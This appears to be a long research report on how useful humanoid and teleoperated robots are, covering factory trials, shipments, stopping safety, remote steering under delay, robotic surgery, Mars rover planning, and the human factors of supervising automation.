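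One customer with ties to Agility has ordered 1,000 of its next model, Digit 5, for $300 million over three years. That is $300,000 per robot, or $100,000 a year. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, worries that the yearly payment is less than the $125,000 Agility spends on materials for each robot of the previous model. If Digit 5 needs the same amount, Agility would recover it in 15 months. Whether it makes a profit depends more on repairs, support and how long the robots last.

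The most detailed account of one job is Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which describes an 11-month project at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, within five millimeters of the right position, and ordinary robot arms then welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and ran for 1,250 hours in total.

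BMW's line needed three parts loaded correctly every 84 seconds. Figure also aimed for more than 99 percent accuracy per shift and no human interventions. It published the targets but not how often the robots met them. Its totals average 72 parts an hour, or three every two and a half minutes, much slower than the line required. Stoppages on the line could explain the difference, so the average doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. Figure does say that the forearm broke down most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

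The project showed that a humanoid could do one factory job for months, but not that the job needed a humanoid. The robot arms beside it were fixed to the floor, and factories have long used similar arms to load parts. BMW's next plan is a better test of versatility. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that the plant will use Figure 03 to put parts in order for the assembly line, a different job in a different department.

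Tesla has made many more robots than it has put to regular work. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus wasn't yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. By September, Tesla was building several hundred a week, but *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that their hands broke and that their software struggled with tasks it hadn't learned. In October, Tesla postponed customer deliveries until late 2027. In its update that month, Tesla said that production had started at Fremont but set no output target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026).

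Michael Tam, an executive at the Chinese robot maker UBTech, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech hoped to reach 80 percent in 2027. The current figure is consistent with Rojas's estimate that it takes two or more robots to match one worker.

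Some robots in China may already be fast enough for narrow jobs. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called the G2 finished 2,283 tasks without an error. It also cut the time for one step in making a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. But any robot should do best in a short trial of a repetitive task, and a special-purpose machine might have been even faster.

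### Who buys them

Humanoid shipments are growing quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The two firms roughly agree, since subtracting the third quarter from Counterpoint's total leaves about 22,000 for the first half.

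They agree less on China's share. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's headline figure of 95 percent both cite IDC, while Black puts the share above 97 percent. The lower figure may count robots delivered in China, and the higher ones may count robots made by Chinese companies. Either way, most humanoids come from China, but little of the detailed evidence about their work comes from there.

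Shipments are a poor measure of usefulness because many buyers don't want the robots for ordinary labor. Unitree, one of the largest makers, sells small humanoids at prices a university can afford. According to its share prospectus, research and education customers provided nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

Estimates of factory demand vary. Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, attributes about half of Chinese demand in 2026 to factories, 30 percent to government and private programs, and 20 percent to exhibitions and demonstrations. Counterpoint says most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. He says most of the others were for entertainment.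 Fang's and Zhou's estimates can both be right, since a factory may buy a robot to test it or collect training data long before the robot does a worker's job.

### The robots without legs

Amazon had 750,000 robots in its warehouses when it began testing Digit in 2023, and it announced its millionth in mid-2025. A million is about 26 times the number of humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026. Most of Amazon's robots are low machines that slide under a shelf or cart and carry it to a person, who picks out the item. Amazon avoided much of the need for walking robots by rearranging its warehouses so that the goods come to the people.

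The size of that fleet shows that wheels are enough to carry things around a flat building. It's weaker evidence about whether robots need hands, because people still do much of the picking. Some of the remaining work, such as moving a tote from a robot cart to a conveyor, is what Digit does at GXO. A humanoid, or a wheeled robot with two arms, could be useful for tasks that special-purpose machines don't do, even if it never replaced any of those machines.

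Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, has built both human-like and tool-like robots. Its earlier warehouse robot, Handle, balanced on two wheels at the ends of its legs. In 2021 the company instead introduced Stretch, which unloads boxes from trucks with a single arm on a heavy base about the size of a pallet. DHL agreed in May 2025 to take another 1,000 Stretch robots and said each could unload up to 700 boxes an hour. No humanoid maker has published a comparable rate from a working warehouse.

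GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from Apptronik over four years, but the plan depends on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Makers have moved in both directions between legs and wheels. 1X built a wheeled humanoid called EVE before it turned to the legged NEO for homes. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot started with walking humanoids and now also sell versions with wheels, so they evidently don't expect one body to suit every customer. In 2025 the Chinese car-parts company Fulin Precision ordered nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled robots to move boxes around its factories.

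### When stopping a robot makes it fall

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest but leaves the power on. Category 0 usually works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because the arm's brakes clamp shut when the power goes off and hold it in place.

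A robot can stand without power only if its center of mass is above the area between its feet or wheels and its joints hold firm. A four-wheeled cart meets both conditions. A humanoid mid-step usually meets neither, and even with both feet on the floor, its knees may fold unless they have brakes. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can therefore make a walking robot fall on the person who pressed the button. Handle, which balanced on two wheels, had the same problem, so the danger comes from having to balance rather than from having legs.

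Black reports that Digit 5 deals with this by putting down its load and squatting when it meets a safety problem it can't interpret. This is closer to a category 1 stop, and it is sensible when the robot has time and space to squat. But the battery, motors and balance software have to keep working, and one of them may have caused the emergency. Someone whose arm is trapped between the robot and a shelf needs the robot to stop pushing at once, and a squat could make the injury worse.

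For now, much of the safety of humanoid robots at work comes from keeping them away from people. At one Schaeffler plant, Digit carried its baskets behind a clear plastic barrier because it couldn't detect people nearby. A low injury rate behind a barrier would be weak evidence that the robot is safe among people. Makers haven't published injury figures that would allow a comparison with wheeled machines.

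Existing standards also leave a gap for industrial robots that have to balance as they move around. According to the proposal for a new standard circulated by the British manufacturing association MTA, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Ordinary mobile robots, by contrast, have had a US standard, R15.08, since 2020, and ANSI lists a 2026 part on what the companies that use them must do.

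The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs, wheels or something else. A working draft existed by June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. In March 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, opened a project to adopt the eventual standard in Europe, and by June ISO had a committee draft under review. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish the standard, but companies are already installing these robots.

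The standard will also apply only in industrial settings. It will not cover the shops, theme parks and public venues that account for much of the recent growth in shipments, even though most people there are visitors with no safety training.

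## How well can people operate robots from a distance?

Keeping people away from a robot is easiest in places they can't enter anyway, such as a damaged nuclear reactor or the surface of Mars. Someone still has to decide what the robot does there, and the oldest solution is to steer it from somewhere safe. Surgeons also steer robots, but for precision. People can do very fine work this way, but usually more slowly than by hand, and a delay in the connection can make them many times slower.

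### How delay leads to overshoot

Suppose an operator moves a gripper toward a cup at 10 centimeters a second, and the picture shows each movement one second after the command. By the time the gripper appears to reach the cup, the operator has sent another second of movement, so the gripper will go 10 centimeters too far. The operator pulls back, sees the gripper keep going, pulls back harder, and overshoots in the other direction. To stop within a centimeter of the cup, the operator would have to move at a centimeter a second, so it is usually quicker to move a little and then wait for the picture.

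Most operators work this out for themselves, according to Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*. Ferrell called the strategy "move-and-wait", and found that it made the cost of delay predictable from how people did the task without one. Leaving out reaction times, the calculation is roughly

T = M + N · d

where T is the total time, M is the time spent moving, N is the number of stops to check the picture, and d is the round-trip delay.

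Ferrell's arm was very simple, so a student of Sheridan's at MIT repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) describes how three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes, and fitted a plate over a peg while watching a television screen. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape through two machines.

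All three operators moved and waited without being told to. Their first moves went too far in every direction, but they improved with practice. The tasks still took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. That multiple would differ for other tasks and delays, but the time rose in line with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The delay affected final positioning most. With a live picture, a smaller hole in the plate made no reliable difference to positioning time, but with the delay it clearly slowed positioning. During the waits, breathing alone could move an operator's hand, and the robot's arm with it, so Black recommended a lock to hold the arm still.

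Moving and waiting works only if the task allows pauses. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people steered a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began pausing in the early trials, and the experimenters had to set a pace and a time limit to stop them. Remote drivers also have to keep pace with traffic. In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulated car remotely, and a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car covers about four meters in that time.

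### Sending a goal instead of a movement

The formula also shows why supervisory control helps so much when the delay is long. Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds of movement to pick up a rock, and an operator who steers it stops and waits eight times to check the picture. If the operator instead marks the rock on the screen and lets the robot do the whole movement at the same speed, there is only one wait.

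| | No delay | One-second delay | Ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, with eight checks | 20 s | 28 s | 1 h 20 min 20 s |
| One goal, and the robot succeeds | 20 s | 21 s | 10 min 20 s |
| The robot fails once and needs a second try | 40 s | 42 s | 20 min 40 s |

With a ten-minute delay, which is realistic for Mars, sending the robot a goal instead of steering it cuts the time by almost seven-eighths. Even a robot that needed seven attempts would finish sooner than one steered by a person. With a one-second delay, a single failed attempt makes sending a goal slower than steering. Sending a goal is therefore worthwhile at any distance if the robot is reliable, and otherwise mainly when the delay is long.

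Distance on Earth doesn't have to cause much delay. Light in an optical fiber takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers and back. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) tested control over that distance, with an average delay of about one second. The video came through Microsoft Teams and the commands passed through a relay server, so most of the delay must have come from the equipment.

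In that study, 24 people in Canada used hand-held virtual-reality controllers to move a bottle 40 centimeters, once with a robot in the same room and once with a robot in Japan. They watched both robots on a monitor. Their ratings of workload and ease of use did not differ significantly between the two, and Capy and colleagues suggest that long-distance teleoperation may be a viable alternative to local control. But 96 percent of people finished the task within about three minutes with the local robot, compared with only 75 percent with the remote one. The robots, the bottles and the grips also differed, so the study can't show how much of that gap came from distance. It does show that people may find a system equally easy to use even when they succeed with it less often.

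### Working without depth or touch

A flat picture makes it hard to judge depth. Black's operators often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it while believing they had lined it up. They learned to use shadows as a guide. They could also wiggle the peg until it looked right, but only when there was no delay. Fifty-five years later, two participants in the Canada-to-Japan study also complained about depth.

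A fixed or narrow camera also leaves much of the surroundings out of view. In 2004 Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues reported that rescue workers using a small robot during a 16-hour disaster drill in Miami spent more time working out the robot's state and what was around it than driving it.

The loss of touch can go unnoticed. Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, and operators sometimes pressed the gripper too hard against the table for it to slide. Because they couldn't feel this, they sometimes moved and waited several times before they found out what was wrong.

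Surgeons at a robotic console have traditionally judged how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue stretch. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) cites early experiments in which force feedback cut tissue-damaging errors to a third. It also cites studies suggesting that surgeons with enough training can use a three-dimensional view to make up for the missing sense of touch. The newest da Vinci model, da Vinci 5, has force feedback, but there is little evidence so far on how much that feature, rather than the model's other improvements, helps patients.

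### Joystick, touchscreen or playback

Operators also have to translate their movements into the robot's. A joystick usually sets the gripper's speed, so a person who wants to move it five centimeters to the left has to push the stick, judge when to let go, and correct. On a touchscreen, the person can put a finger where the gripper should be.

García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues compared the two methods in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026). Twenty people in Bristol, England, used a robot arm in Genoa, Italy, to wipe a surface, as a nuclear worker might when checking for contamination. The round-trip delay was under 100 milliseconds. A third method played back a prepared movement after a single click.

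| | Game controller | Touchscreen | One-click playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 5.38 min | 2.50 min | Not compared |
| Workload, out of 100 | 52 | 43 | 31 |
| Coverage of a wavy path | 84.1% | 90.7% | Not compared |
| Excess area wiped around a rectangle | 17.3% | 4.2% | Not compared |

The touchscreen was a clear improvement on average, although nine of the 20 also finished within three minutes with the joystick. A force sensor and controller in Genoa did an important part of the work by keeping the pressure on the surface steady. The operator only had to guide the sideways movement, and the connection between the two countries couldn't disturb the pressure.

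Playback required the least work, but García Cárdenas and colleagues included it as a lower limit on workload and do not propose it for real decontamination. It works only when the task is fully known in advance and doesn't change. If someone had moved the surface, the robot would have wiped the wrong place.

### When the machine helps to steer

People are bad at applying steady pressure through a screen, so it is a good job for a machine. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to assembly work with less than a millimeter of clearance. Their "copilot" adds a small correction to each of the operator's commands. It learned by trial and error in a simulation, where the operator was replaced by a simple model built from less than five minutes of human steering.

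Twelve beginners fitted gears and pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts onto bolts. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30 percent for the nuts, and people reported less effort. When a person reached for a peg, the copilot centered the gripper above it but let the person decide when to grasp. Recordings of copilot-assisted successes were also better for training robots. Robots trained on them inserted a gear in 9 of 20 attempts, compared with none in 20 for robots trained on the same number of unassisted successes.

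A machine that can try the whole task itself raises a harder problem, which is how much weight to give it when it and the person disagree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a person's commands with those of π0.5, the general-purpose robot model, like this:

movement = α · (robot's command) + (1 − α) · (person's command)

When the person leaves the controls alone, α is 1 and the robot works by itself. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what happens when the person steps in. Under "takeover", α drops to 0 and the person has full control. Under "blending", α stays at one half. Under the third rule, α is close to 1 if the two commands point the same way, one half if they are at right angles, and close to 0 if they point in opposite directions.

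| Success rate | Robot alone | Person alone | Takeover | Blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, 13 people | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Simulation, 14 people | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |

On the real robot, which stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup, every combination of person and robot did much better than either alone, and people had to steer less than half the time. A robot that fails more than nine times in ten on its own can still be useful if it handles the easy stretches well and a person corrects it at the right moments. Takeover, the most successful rule on the real robot, is a form of traded control and doesn't mix the person's commands with the robot's.

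In the simulation, giving the operator's and the robot's commands equal weight worked no better than having the operator steer alone. One task required a long movement in the opposite direction from the robot's command, and opposed commands with equal weight largely cancel out.

Other kinds of help have also hindered operators. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes an assistance method that easily trapped the robot in a grasp the person didn't want, although steering without help took more time and more joystick commands. Varga and colleagues had people guide a simulated surgical instrument along a wire without touching it. A guiding force that grew in proportion to the error reduced both the contacts and the time, but a more elaborate force that stiffened progressively brought no significant improvement.

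Help from the robot can add to the operator's mental workload when the task is easy. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people in three groups steer a pair of robot arms. One group had no help, one had help triggered by fixed rules, and one had help triggered by signs of stress in their faces, pulse and movements. On the easiest task, putting blocks in a cup, the unassisted group rated their mental workload at 4.3 out of 10, and the assisted groups rated theirs at 5.9 and 6.2. The group with fixed rules reported the most negative feelings. People were watching the blocks so closely that they missed the on-screen warnings that the robot was about to take over, and some pulled against it.

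On harder tasks, users of the stress-triggered system reported the fewest negative feelings. But they completed only 40 percent of a test-tube task on average, compared with 53 percent for people without help. The system also identified the operator's state correctly only about a quarter of the time. These differences are tentative because each group had ten people, but they are a good reason to measure how much work people finish as well as their mood.

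### Surgery from across the room

Robotic surgery is the most successful use of teleoperation, and it usually avoids the problem of delay because the surgeon sits a few meters from the patient. The surgeon gets a magnified three-dimensional view, and the system filters out hand tremor. Staff at the bedside change instruments and can step in if something goes wrong.

How much robotic surgery benefits patients depends on the operation and the surgeon. In a trial that David Jayne and colleagues reported in 2017, 471 people with rectal cancer had either robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1 percent of the robotic operations and 12.2 percent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. In REAL, a larger Chinese trial, the surgeons had a lot of experience with both methods. Results published in 2025 showed that within three years,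 cancer came back in or near the pelvis in 1.6 percent of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0 percent after ordinary keyhole surgery.

Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 and found 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions linked to robotic surgery. In some cases, broken pieces of instruments fell into patients. US surgeons did more than 1.7 million robotic operations in that period, so the reported rate was low, but hospitals don't report everything. The robot also didn't necessarily cause the harm in each report, since patients die during conventional surgery too.

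Surgeons need practice, often dozens of operations, before they match those results. In an experiment in *How Surgeons Master Robots* (Nandi, 2026), people guided a ring along a curved rail with a da Vinci research system. With training they became faster, dropped the ring less often and hit the rail less. The distance they turned the instruments did not fall in the same way, which suggests that some parts of the skill take longer to learn.

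Surgeons can also operate over long distances if the connection is good enough. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a dedicated fiber link with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. In June 2025 Vipul Patel, in Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, with a surgical team standing by in the operating room. Somebody at the bedside has to be able to finish the operation if the link fails, which limits what remote surgery can do for places without surgeons.

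### Humanoids with surgical tools

A da Vinci system is large and expensive, and it can only do surgery. Researchers in San Diego have tried replacing it with teleoperated humanoids that hold ordinary keyhole instruments. These instruments pivot where they enter the body, so the tip moves left when the handle moves right. A robot has to keep the pivot point still to avoid tearing the incision. Da Vinci's arms are built to do this, while a humanoid has to coordinate its joints.

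*LapSurgie* (2025), an earlier paper from the group, states that a general-purpose humanoid risks being a "jack-of-all-trades but master of none". In July 2026 the group reported the first operations on live animals. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team completed two, one with a humanoid and a human surgeon working side by side. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that both were gallbladder removals on anesthetized pigs and one pig had minor bleeding, which the team quickly stopped.

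Ryan Broderick, the surgeon at the controls, noticed a delay and had to recalibrate during the operations. His colleague Shanglei Liu said the instruments collided and needed constant repositioning, and compared this to the early days of robotic surgery. Liu said the project took nine months from first idea to live operation, whereas the original surgical robots took decades. But the team could build on those decades of work, so later progress may not be as quick.

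Two pigs are far too few to show how safe the method is, but the trial does show that a human shape can be useful in a machine that makes none of the decisions. Humanoids take up less room than a da Vinci, are easier to transport, and use instruments that hospitals already own. Those advantages might justify some loss of precision in a small clinic, on a ship or on a space station, though there is much less reason to accept it in a large hospital that performs surgery every day.

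### Inside the reactors at Fukushima

Operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, have worked close enough to their robots that delay has not been their main problem. Thick concrete blocks radio signals, so many of the robots trail a cable, which can snag. In October 2011, a damaged cable cut off contact with Quince, a tracked robot, inside one reactor building. In 2015, a snake-like robot got stuck about ten meters into its route. Another robot, nicknamed Scorpion, got stuck in debris in 2017. The plant's owner, TEPCO, abandoned all three because nobody could go in and pull them out.

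Operators have also succeeded at tasks that no worker could have attempted in person. In July 2017 a swimming robot about the size of a loaf of bread took the first pictures of what was probably melted fuel. In 2024 TEPCO sent in a telescopic arm to collect some. It stopped in September when the cameras failed, since nobody could steer the arm without a picture. In November it brought out a piece weighing 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes in the three reactors.

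Teleoperated robots have worked at Fukushima for looking around and taking samples, but they are still a long way from clearing the site. A human-shaped robot would not have avoided most of the failures. The openings into the reactors are often narrow pipes, so the robots that got through were shaped to fit them.

### Driving on Mars

People can't steer a Mars rover in real time, because a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there. Rover drivers study pictures from the previous drive, choose a route, test the commands in a simulation, and send a plan that usually covers a day or more. The rover carries it out while they wait.

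Rover drivers on Earth used to plan most of the path around rocks. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, maps the ground with its cameras as it drives and picks its own way around obstacles. It drove this way for 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers it covered in its first Martian year, and for about 90 percent of its total distance by the end of 2025. People still choose the destination, and with good reason. In 2009 an older rover, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft sand, and months of careful commands from Earth failed to free it.

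NASA has begun to automate part of the drivers' own work too. Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on December 8 and 10, 2025, driving 210 meters the first day and 246 the second. Claude studied pictures taken from orbit and chose a series of points for the rover to drive through. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and made small changes before sending them. Pictures taken at ground level, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow stretch, so the engineers specified that part of the route more closely.

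Two drives are too few to show how often such a planner would make a serious mistake. But this is a good place to use one, because people can take an hour to check a plan. The rover still has to deal with a slipping wheel by itself, whoever planned the route.

### Where steering is enough

Direct steering makes sense when the signal's round trip takes no more than a few tenths of a second, the operator can see well, and the work justifies a skilled person's full attention. Surgery meets all three conditions. Steering can also work with a delay of a few seconds if nothing moves while the operator waits, as in Black's experiments, but it becomes slow and tiring. Once the delay reaches minutes, the robot has to carry out whole movements by itself, even if it does them clumsily.

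The robot should make fast corrections itself, such as those that keep a steady pressure on a surface, however far away the operator is. The experiments with shared control suggest that the robot should handle other parts of the task only where it does them better than the person, and that it should be obvious who is in control.

A household robot operated with a half-second delay falls between these cases. An operator could steer it to pick up a sock, one careful move at a time, but could not catch a glass that the robot's elbow had knocked off the table.

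## How well do people supervise machines that mostly run themselves?

Once a robot carries out whole movements by itself, its operator spends most of the time watching. That sounds easier than steering, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it can be the harder job. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a person waited to take over. Her argument has four steps:

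1. Designers think people are unreliable, so they automate everything they can.
2. People keep the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, along with noticing when something has gone wrong and dealing with it.
3. Those tasks take skill, which people used to maintain by running the plant themselves. Automation takes that practice away.
4. When people do have to take over, something is usually wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

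An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots it in both directions. A skilled operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators wouldn't have. People whose first robotics job is monitoring humanoids may also lack experience of manual control.

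She also saw a problem with human monitoring. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person, then asks a person to check the computer. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Figure's Helix 02, for example, sets a target for every joint 200 times a second, so a supervisor can only judge whether the hand seems to be reaching for the right cup.

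### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. The double steps came at irregular intervals, about 12 times every half hour, and the session lasted two hours.

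People get worse at detecting targets the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual decline came within 15 minutes.

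Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the drop in how many problems people report as a watch goes on. A supervisor who fails to report a twitch in a robot's gripper may have missed it, or may have noticed it and decided it didn't matter. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1978 analysis of 30 studies by A. Craig that supports the second explanation. People began by expecting too many targets, then cut back their reports toward the true rate. If so, the supervisor of a reliable robot reasonably learns to report less. A 2021 experiment by Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence of both causes, and of moments when people stopped responding altogether.

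Bainbridge took Mackworth's work to mean that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, which is too strong as a general rule. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. A working robot is also more interesting to watch than a blank dial. But a supervisor who consistently missed a fifth of all failures would be a weak safeguard even if their performance never declined.

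### Losing track of what the machine is doing

A person supervising a machine may be alert and still not know enough to take over. Taking over requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People build up this knowledge as they control a process, but may not if they only watch it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that involved choosing routes. They compared five arrangements, from people making every choice alone to leaving every choice to an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Then the program broke down and everyone had to decide unaided.

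People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after it broke down. They could still recall the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris blamed the change from active to passive processing, because people who had kept part of the decision did better.

Supervisors may not realize that they have lost track of what is happening. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. They were slower to recognize hazards than people who were driving. Asking supervisors whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to tell whether they are.

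### Relying on a machine that is usually right

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people three jobs on one screen. They steered a marker and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the person had to catch it.

When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 percent. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. People therefore relied too much on the automation mostly because they turned to other work while it seemed to be working. That is sensible as long as the automation works, and employers want people who look after robots to do other work at the same time.

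Automated advice can mislead people as well. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on systems that help doctors make decisions. Most studies found that the systems improved performance overall, but doctors could make new errors by following bad advice. Macnamara (2026) argues that people may be especially prone to this with AI, because older automation followed fixed rules while many AI systems imitate experts. If so, people may check a robot less closely when it explains its plan fluently than when it only beeps, just as other human-like cues can raise trust without justifying it.

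### Skills that fade

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was still mostly good, even though many rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a moving map and recognizing a failed instrument. The results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected manual skill to suffer, but support her concern about diagnosis.

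A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* may show a faster decline among doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

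### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and measures such as workload, performance and awareness. A rank correlation ranges from −1, if the measure fell with every increase in automation, to 1, if it rose with every increase. A negative number is therefore good for workload but bad for performance and awareness.

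| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people tended to perform better and have a lower workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They doubted that a medium amount of automation would avoid the problem, since each increase seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk.

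The effect looked much stronger when the machine chose actions as well as presenting information. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a good reason for caution but not a dependable estimate. Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants.

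Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on eight crews of professional nuclear operators. The crews worked in a full control-room simulator with a system that automated their written procedures to different degrees. They did not handle faults significantly worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved on one measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

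Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve in the plant had failed but the automation itself hadn't. They also objected that:

- eight crews were too few to rule out a difference;
- the study had no measure of routine performance;
- the awareness test asked which readings mattered, but not what the readings were;
- the operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop with more automation.

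Endsley later accepted all of these points except the one about the valve, which she rejected because faults in surrounding equipment are a typical way for automation to fail. She also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58 percent of which involved poor awareness or people being out of the loop. The list shows that the problem happens to professionals, but not how often, because it leaves out the flights on which crews coped. Wickens and colleagues accept that we still don't know how large the effect is in complex real work.

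A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), found a milder version of this problem. In it, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted planes that might come too close, and for the other half, it moved one of the planes out of the way. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the others did, but took 12.1 seconds longer. A delay that long is far too long if a robot is about to tip a pan of hot oil, though it may not matter if the robot has stopped in front of a cupboard.

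### An Uber, two airliners and a missile battery

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

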